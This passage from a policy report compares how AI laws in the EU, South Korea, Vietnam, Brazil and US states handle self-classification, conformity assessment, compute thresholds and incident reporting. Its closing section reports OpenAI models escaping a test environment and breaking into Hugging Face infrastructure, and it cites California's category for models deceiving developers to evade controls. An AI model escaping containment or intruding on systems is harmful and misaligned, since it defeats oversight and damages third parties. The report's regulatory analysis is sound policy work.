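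Uncertainty can also make companies too cautious. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reported that only 2 per cent of AI startups had plans for complying with the Act, and reported fears that many would design products as if they were high-impact. One startup employee had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to work through. The ministry has begun revising its guidelines and aims to publish them in January 2027, or by mid-year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

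For now, a wrong classification carries little legal risk. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates companies or imposes fines, although the duties already apply. Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. For high-impact systems, the Act allows fines only for companies that disobey an order to stop or correct a breach.

The state also has few people to look for mistakes. A lawmaker's inquiry found in October that the eight National Information Society Agency employees who work on high-impact AI all have other duties too (최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토*). The agency's head said he would consider hiring more.

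### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, also requires providers to classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. A provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of a high- or medium-risk result before the system is used, and can ask the ministry for guidance if the classification is unclear. Low-risk results don't require the same notification, although they are the ones most worth checking.

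Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text provides for a preliminary assessment by the company and lets the authorities reclassify the system afterwards.

### One CV tool under both tests

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, extracts each applicant's degrees, employers and dates, and stores them in a database recruiters can search.

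Under the EU test, the software is not part of a toy, a lift or any other Annex I product, so Article 6(1) does not apply. But employers use it to handle job applications, which is a use listed in Annex III. It meets the first condition for an exemption, because turning a document into database fields is a narrow procedural task. The company also has to check whether the software profiles applicants. Copying down a degree does not evaluate the applicant, but using the dates to estimate how long they are likely to stay in a job would. If the software only copies, the company can sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements once it has written down this reasoning and registered the tool.

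The exemption may not apply. If the software often fails to recognise degrees from foreign universities, a recruiter who searches for graduates will miss applicants who hold them, even though the tool has never scored anyone. Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as treating analysis and filtering as a single high-risk activity where they may restrict access to jobs. The company should therefore test how accurately the tool fills in the fields before it calls the task procedural.

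In South Korea, the same tool falls within the hiring area, so the company next considers how serious the tool's effects are. Lee compares software that corrects typing errors in a CV with software that ranks applicants, and regards only the second as effectively deciding who is rejected. The filing tool is closer to the first, so the company could reasonably conclude that it is not high-impact. The company has nothing to register, but Lee advises recording the reasons, because a company without a record cannot prove that it carried out the review.

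The company then adds a feature that scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the top ten. With this feature, the tool is high-impact in the EU. The score evaluates how well a person would do a job, which is profiling, so no exemption is available even if recruiters read every CV and often ignore the ranking. The feature also changes the tool's intended purpose, so the company cannot rely on the old assessment and must complete a conformity assessment before it supplies the new version.

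Under the Korean test, the ranking tool is probably high-impact, but the answer depends largely on how employers use it. Lee argues that a manager's signature makes little difference if the manager just adopts the ranking, and that an approval button alone may be evidence that the human role was a formality. 김 reports that when staff only consult a score, the company has to establish how much the score affected the result. Kang wants clearer criteria for doing so. The provider may not know how much its tool affects the result, since one customer may interview only the top ten applicants while another reads all the applications, so this is a good case for asking the ministry.

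An employer could also add ranking on its own, for example by connecting the database to a general-purpose chatbot and asking it to order the candidates. Under Article 25 of the EU Act, an employer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must then give the employer information and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The company could easily add that restriction to its instructions, while the employer might not realise that it had become a provider.

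## How often do providers classify their systems correctly?

Nobody knows how often providers classify their systems correctly. No regulator appears to have published an error rate for self-classification under an AI law in force. The EU's classification rules do not apply yet and South Korea is still in its grace period, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have estimated how many systems should be classified as high-risk, tested people on sample cases and watched employees classify their own products. In one small experiment, people with no stake in the result got about a third of the easy cases wrong.

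### How many systems ought to be high-risk?

If researchers knew how many systems should be classified as high-risk, they could compare that number with the number providers report as high-risk. In 2021 the European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of 628 German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is the largest check on that forecast since the Act came into force. The institute used an OpenAI search model to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' websites and product material. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and two human reviewers then checked the labels and discussed any they disputed.

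The reviewers could not classify 69 of the startups, mostly because the public descriptions left out information needed to classify them. For example, one company sold motion-tracking software to sports clubs and clinics without stating whether it could identify people. Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4 per cent) had at least one high-risk use. Another 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and 270 were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's forecast does not apply to German AI startups.

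That conclusion is too strong, because the Commission counted applications, while the institute counted startups and classed each one by its riskiest use. The startups averaged about four uses each. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, 6 or 7 per cent of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the forecast, but if most of their uses were high-risk, the share would be well above the forecast. The institute also did not apply the exemptions in Article 6(3), because it lacked guidance on them, so some of the 142 could probably treat their systems as exempt.

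The language models and the reviewers also classified some startups differently based on the same websites. The models rated 197 of the 559 startups as high-risk, but the reviewers overruled 55 of those ratings, which lowered the high-risk share from 35 to 25 per cent. The reviewers found no high-risk startup that the models had missed, but they saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

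Authorities could compare these findings with the EU database once providers have to register, though the findings don't show how the startups would classify themselves. If only 2 or 3 per cent of German startups registered a system, either as high-risk or as exempt, an authority would have good reason to ask why. The institute has published its code, so the authority could run the same search and look up the companies missing from the database. Some would have an innocent explanation, such as having redesigned or dropped the product.

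An earlier study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), covered 106 systems for use inside companies and relied on drafts of the law. It classified 18 per cent of the systems as high-risk, 42 per cent as low-risk and 40 per cent as unclear. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. One problem was whether a company legally required to look for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. Legislators have since rewritten several of the provisions involved, including the definition of "safety component", so the 40 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest.

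### Honest errors

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) measured classification accuracy directly. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, and gave them the relevant articles of the draft Act. Each participant classified four systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk, then classified four more with the help of a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to one of the classes.

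The researchers scored only the four systems that the draft dealt with: a spam filter, a chatbot, software that recognises patients' emotions, and remote biometric identification of political protesters. Without the tree, participants gave 21 right answers out of 32 (65.6 per cent). Those with a legal background got 10 out of 14 right, and the others 11 out of 18. With the tree, the total rose to 23 out of 32, which is weak evidence that the tree helps.

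The participants also disagreed a great deal with one another. Hanif and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Without the tree, alpha was 0.32 for the obvious cases and 0.23 for four harder ones. Even with the tree, nearly half of those who classified the emotion-recognition software considered it only limited-risk, because it was meant to help patients. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

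A real provider might do better than the participants, who spent about a minute and a half on each case and had only a short description to go on. A company knows its own product and can pay a lawyer. But its product may also be harder to classify than a spam filter.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's tests. They had 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff use it to classify systems from their own work. The researchers watched 11 of them. Ten of these answered a follow-up survey, and half of those who responded to the item on confidence felt confident classifying a system with the tool on their own. The other 67 employees worked unobserved, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions.

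Nine of the 21 named the question of whether another EU law required an outside body to assess their product. The whole test for AI in regulated products depends on this question, but few engineers know enough to answer it. They would have to know which of about 20 product laws applies and what procedure that law prescribes.

These figures measure difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several people misclassify their systems but did not calculate an error rate. When asked about prohibited practices, some participants considered possible misuse of the system instead of its intended purpose. The researchers also warn that people who know the term "safety component" from EU machinery law might apply the wrong definition without noticing. Some of the 46 employees who reported no difficulty may therefore have misclassified their systems. Users rated access to an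 expert as the most helpful form of support, but only about 9 per cent of the 67 opened the expert's contact details.

Users opened the definitions and worked examples most often. Even the examples in the Commission's draft guidelines will not prevent every error, because experts still disagree about some systems. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (November 2026), five experts classified two open-source systems. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two commented that the documentation alone did not support applying the biometric categorisation rule, which had decided the segmentation tool's class.

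Hiring software therefore seems to be one of the easier cases to classify, at least when it ranks or filters applicants. If the maker of a CV-ranking tool classified it as exempt, a misunderstanding of the law would be a less convincing explanation than for an accounting tool.

### Self-serving judgement

Unlike the people in these experiments, a provider has to pay the compliance costs that follow from its classification. Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 study for the Commission cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. In the institute's sample, the median startup had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk class. A high-risk classification could therefore cost a typical startup between a tenth and a fifth of the money it had raised.

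Some people expect companies to over-classify their systems rather than under-classify them. appliedAI assumed in 2023 that a company in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe, and commentators in South Korea have voiced a similar fear about startups there. Neither had data on what companies do. Over-classification is plausible for a large bank, which has a compliance department and a reputation to protect, but less so for a small startup in the EU, where an honest mistake costs little if the company corrects it in time.

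There seems to be no documented case yet of an AI provider narrowing a product's stated purpose to escape the high-risk rules, but it is easy to see how one could. The institute's example is software that plans staff shifts, which may be low-risk if it works from predicted customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. A company that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties could remove the employee data, in which case the law would have done some good. It could also keep the data and describe the product as a tool for predicting customer numbers. The paperwork might look the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to check what data the software actually uses.

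A provider can also choose where one system ends and the next begins. *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives the example of a recruitment platform with four parts. One part screens CVs and another analyses video interviews, and both are high-risk. A third helps recruiters draft interview notes and has only transparency duties. The fourth summarises feedback from candidates and is low-risk. A company may do more work than the law requires if it treats the platform as one system, and may overlook a high-risk part if it draws the boundaries too narrowly.

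The institute presents this as a practical difficulty for companies that want to comply, but it also gives less willing companies room to choose how they classify their systems. The note-drafting assistant uses data from the CV and video tools, so it could pass their assessments on to the recruiter in its notes. Its provider could still argue that it only helps with writing. The Commission's draft guidance on linked systems partly closes this gap.

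Researchers could start looking for this behaviour now, because archived product pages show how companies described their software before the high-risk rules applied. If a company dropped the word "ranking" from its website late in 2027 but its customers still received a ranked list, that would be fairly strong evidence of strategic classification. A low number of registrations would be weaker evidence, because honest errors could explain it just as well.

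### Thresholds that only the developer can measure

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed a training-compute threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

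Even an informed outsider's estimate of the computation used to train a model can be far off. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had guessed that the initial training took about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly the work of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thought half as many chips was more likely. He also thought Anthropic had probably used a more precise number format, in which each chip performs about half as many operations per second. Together, these changes cut his estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25.

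Both of his figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the error would not have changed the model's status there. But his old figure is three times South Korea's threshold of 10^26, and his new one is below it. A Korean official who relied on the old estimate would have wrongly suspected the developer of failing to report a model. A developer that understated its compute by a similar factor could escape the rule, and outsiders would have trouble proving the understatement.

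The total also depends on what the developer counts. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. Developers now also use a lot of computing to generate artificial training data, to train models on the outputs of other models and to improve their reasoning after pre-training. Rules often leave some of this out. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 to generate data crosses a threshold of 10^25 only if both count. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure does include training after pre-training.

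Uncertainty about past training runs also makes it harder to plan supervision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Even the low end would be a lot of work for a regulator. But if outside estimates of compute are generally too high, as they were for Claude, such forecasts may be too high as well.

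McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and it expects the change to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most competitors. This makes it harder to dismiss the disclosure as an attempt to avoid regulation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pre-training loss as a different measure for voluntary limits on AI development. It shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. It would therefore miss any ability a model gained at that stage. But a regulator could check a loss figure more easily than a compute total, because it could run the pre-trained model on text of its own choosing if the developer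 gave it access.

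## How does a provider certify its own compliance?

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including hiring, the provider of a high-risk system carries out the conformity assessment alone. It checks its own file, signs a declaration and puts a CE marking on the product. No authority has to approve the result or read the file.

### Internal control, step by step

Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act sets out the full procedure, which starts with a quality management system. Article 17 requires written policies on matters such as design control, testing, data management and incident reporting, and on who in the company is responsible for each. At the CV company, these policies would state who may approve a new version of the ranking software and how often staff test it for bias. Smaller firms may set up a simpler system.

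The company also writes the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how accurate the system is for particular groups. Staff must sign and date the test reports.

Annex VI then sets out the check in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality system satisfies Article 17. It reviews its documentation to judge whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for customers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. It also confirms that the documentation matches how the system was developed and how it will be monitored after sale. Annex VI does not require new tests or a written report of the check.

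Article 9 requires tests during development against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses them. In the earlier example, women reached the CV software's top tier at two-thirds of the men's rate (12 per cent against 18). The software would fail if the company had set its minimum at four-fifths, but pass if it had chosen three-fifths. The AI Act sets no minimum ratio, though the company would still have to comply with discrimination law.

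If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it draws up a declaration of conformity, which names the person who signed it and states that the provider alone is responsible. It then adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles, and registers the system in the EU database.

| Step | What it produces | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Written policies and procedures | Authorities, on request |
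| Technical documentation | A file on design, data, tests and risks | Authorities, on request |
| Check against Articles 8 to 15 | The provider's own conclusion | Nobody outside, unless the provider records it |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement | Authorities and, through the database, the public |
| CE marking | A mark on the product, its interface or its documents | Customers |
| Registration | An entry with the system's purpose, basic logic and instructions | The public, with exceptions |

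The exceptions are systems for policing, migration and border control, which providers register in a restricted part of the database, and systems for critical infrastructure, which they register nationally.

The instructions for use are probably the most informative public document. They must give the accuracy the provider measured and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. A trade union could check whether the CV company reports separate results for older applicants, though it could not see the tests behind them.

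If the provider is based outside the EU, two outsiders see some of the paperwork. The importer has to verify that the provider carried out the assessment and drew up the documents. The provider's authorised representative in the EU has to verify the same things, and must resign and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. The Act requires both to check that the documents exist, but doesn't require either to test the system.

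The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count, so a company that retrains its ranking model every month could describe the retraining in its original file and avoid a new assessment. The provider must keep the file for ten years, but it must keep the system's logs only for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. An authority that receives an applicant's complaint a year later may find the test reports but no record of how the system scored that applicant.

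### When a notified body takes part

The remaining Annex III area is biometrics, which includes identifying people remotely by their faces and inferring their emotions. A provider of such a system may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

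Assessment by a notified body is much more demanding than internal control. The notified body examines the quality system and the technical file, and can use the training and test data when necessary. It must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and may examine the trained model as a last resort. It can refuse a certificate, and it carries out periodic audits after issuing one. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years.

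Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. If a medical device needs assessment by a notified body under that law, the same body also checks the AI requirements. If the law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following product standards, the manufacturer must also follow AI standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15. Machinery is now an exception because the European Union's amending regulation moved it out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

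### Harmonised standards

Articles 8 to 15 require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such phrases into requirements an engineer can test. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, whose joint committee on AI drafts them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that publication, and only to the requirements the standard covers.

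The standards are late, which is another reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The first, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the reference. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

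EN 18286 therefore helps with the first step of internal control but does little to show whether the product itself complies. A company could follow the standard exactly and still approve biased ranking software because its own threshold was too lenient. The standard also does not exempt a maker of facial recognition from assessment by a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15.

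The drafters have been trying to catch up for more than a year. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

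The makeup of the committee that writes the standards is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that a little over half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint from someone who had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

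CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, a European consumer body, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But national standards bodies cast the formal votes, and ANEC does not have a vote.

If the remaining standards are not delivered, or do not adequately address fundamental rights, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. If neither exists, a provider of hiring software may still use internal control, but it has to interpret "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" on its own.

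### South Korea's duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act asks less of a company before it sells a high-impact system. Article 34 requires the company to:

- make and carry out a risk management plan
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- protect users
- have people manage and supervise the system
- keep documents showing what it did to make the system safe and reliable

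Korea has no declaration of conformity, marking or public register. But the government's draft enforcement decree required companies to publish the main points of their plans, with the name and contact details of the person supervising the system, and to keep the documents for five years. An EU provider does not have to publish its risk management plan or name a supervisor, so the Korean rules are more open in this respect.

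The duty to protect "users" has limited value for job applicants, because the user of CV software would normally be the employer. The Act defines users as those who receive the AI product or service, and has a separate term for people whose lives, safety or rights the product or service significantly affects.

Article 35 requires companies only to "endeavour" to assess a high-impact system's effects on people's fundamental rights. Government bodies must give preference to products that have had such an assessment, which gives companies that sell to ministries an incentive to carry one out, but the CV company has little reason to do so if its customers are supermarkets. Article 30 similarly encourages companies to seek outside certification but doesn't require it.

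### Arguments for internal control

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission justified its choice by arguing that the sector was very innovative, that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and that internal checks combined with strong enforcement after sale would be a reasonable solution for an early phase. Recital 125 of the Act adds that existing certifiers were experienced in product safety, where the risks are different. For example, a body that knows how to test a lift may not know how to test hiring software for discrimination.

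The shortage of assessors still seems to be the best argument for letting providers certify their own systems. In the 2026 amendment, legislators listed delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks among the problems that had made compliance harder. If every high-risk system needed a certificate, providers might have to wait months, and assessors would be under pressure to approve files quickly.

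Cost is a weaker argument for self-assessment, at least on the Commission's figures. The proposal estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or less than 5 per cent of the price. Those figures look low for a serious examination of data and models, but even several times as much would be tolerable for a product sold to hundreds of employers. Delay probably matters more, because a provider that finds a fault in its software should be able to fix it without waiting for an outsider.

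Supporters can also point out that a provider that signs the declaration accepts legal responsibility for compliance and gives an authority a specific statement to test. A notified body's certificate might let the provider shift some of the blame.

The threat of being sued puts only limited additional pressure on providers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. A rejected job applicant would first have to suspect that the software was at fault, and would then normally have to sue under discrimination law, probably against the employer rather than the provider.

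### Objections and proposals

Data protection authorities objected to internal control from the start. In their joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for an outside assessment before sale as the general rule for high-risk AI. Under that rule, an outside assessor would have reviewed the CV company's choice of threshold while it was still easy to change.

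The lack of an outside assessor is more serious because the requirements are vague. The CV company decides what to measure, how much bias to accept and whether it has met its own limit. Precise standards would reduce the company's discretion, but they would do so by moving the decision to a committee that applicants did not choose either.

Annex VI does not require a provider to consult the people its system will affect. Recital 65 suggests involving outside experts and stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing risk measures, but recitals do not create duties. This is both a democratic and a practical weakness. Applicants with career breaks, for instance, might tell the CV company that its software treats a gap between jobs as a warning sign, which its engineers may never have thought to test.

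The critics' main proposal, outside assessment, would not be easy to carry out until there are enough competent assessors, and notified bodies have weaknesses of their own. It would be easier for the Commission to require a written report of the Annex VI check, including the thresholds and the reasons for them, and to put a summary in the database. The Commission could also start with outside assessment for only a few uses, such as software that rejects applicants automatically.

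Under Article 43 of the Act, the Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas without new legislation, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control has worked, the Commission will need authorities to examine files that nobody has complained about. If authorities only respond to complaints, a low number of known failures will be weak evidence that internal control works.

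### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of delegated certification comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing began running a unit for this purpose in 2009, and it selected and paid the unit's members. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

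In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the software to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in a 2020 review that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told investigators they had not known.

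The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it.

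Official reviewers disagreed about how far delegation itself was to blame. The committee found conflicts of interest built into the arrangement. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should continue, with improvements. The inspector general took a position between the two in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Congress kept delegation in its reform of December 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with that work.

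The comparison with internal control is strongest for changes made late in development. Boeing's engineers made MCAS more powerful, and the officials who needed to reconsider its risks did not learn of the change. Under the AI Act, the CV company decides whether a change to its model is substantial, and it does not have to notify anyone if it decides the change is not. The pressure on staff is also similar. A compliance officer who fails a product just before launch delays their employer's revenue, and the Act does not give that officer the protection Congress gave Boeing's employees.

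The case also weakens the argument from liability, because the prospect of losing far more than €15 million in fines did not make Boeing reveal what it knew about MCAS in time. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, and the grounding of the aircraft cost it many billions more.

The EU, however, has delegated more than the FAA did. The FAA certified the aircraft itself and could take back any task it had delegated, whereas no authority approves hiring software. A crash is also impossible to hide. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, and regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second accident, but biased CV software could run for years before anyone compared its results.

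Most AI errors are less deadly than a plane crash and easier to reverse, which justifies lighter checks for many products. The Boeing 737 MAX is also a single case, chosen because it was a disaster. In the ten years before the second MAX crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a large US airline, and manufacturers' employees had helped to certify the aircraft those airlines flew. The FAA supervised those employees using detailed technical rules and decades of accident investigations. The EU's market surveillance authorities, by contrast, will start with only one harmonised standard, on quality management, unless the others are in force before December 2027.

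## Do providers report the harm their systems cause?

Companies often report harm late and sometimes leave out the worst part, judging by self-driving cars and medical devices, two industries where outsiders have been able to check. AI laws have produced almost no figures so far. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems will not take practical effect before December 2027. New York's law starts in January 2027, and California's first annual summary of incidents is not due before then.

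### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. The provider then carries out its own investigation, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

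As with the harm notice in Canada's lapsed bill, reporting depends largely on what the company notices. An employer that identifies a serious incident must also tell the provider and the authority, which gives the authority a second source. But if the CV software marks down older applicants and neither the provider nor the employer compares scores by age, neither has anything to report.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. One of its examples is recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, so the reporting duty covers bias. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after that summer's amendment of the Act.

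Article 73 was not postponed, but no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The exemption for older systems also covers incident reporting, so a CV tool on sale to private employers by then is not subject to Article 73 unless its design changes significantly.

It is also unclear whether a provider can be fined for failing to report an incident. The Act's €15 million fine applies to breaches of the provider duties listed in Article 16, which do not include incident reporting. Article 16 does require a quality management system with reporting procedures, so an authority could probably fine a provider that had no such procedures. It would be harder to fine a provider that had good procedures but ignored them, and national penalty rules may have to cover that case. The 2026 amendment closed this gap for systems the AI Office supervises, such as a hiring tool that a model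 developer builds on its own model. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the AI Office can impose the same fine for a breach of any applicable provision.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

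California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies only to frontier developers. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
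- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses a similar definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier law that covers incident reporting.

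Colorado, by contrast, repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains no duty to report harm to the state. Instead, an employer that rejects an applicant with the help of ranking software must tell the applicant within 30 days what role the software played. The law applies from January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

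| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover in AI Office cases; otherwise partly up to national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Serious incident with one of the largest general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
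| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
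| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Adverse decision that software materially influenced | 30 days | The person affected | $20,000 per violation |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

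California reached a different result on the same facts, taking the view that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack fell outside the law's definition because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, called the narrowing a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

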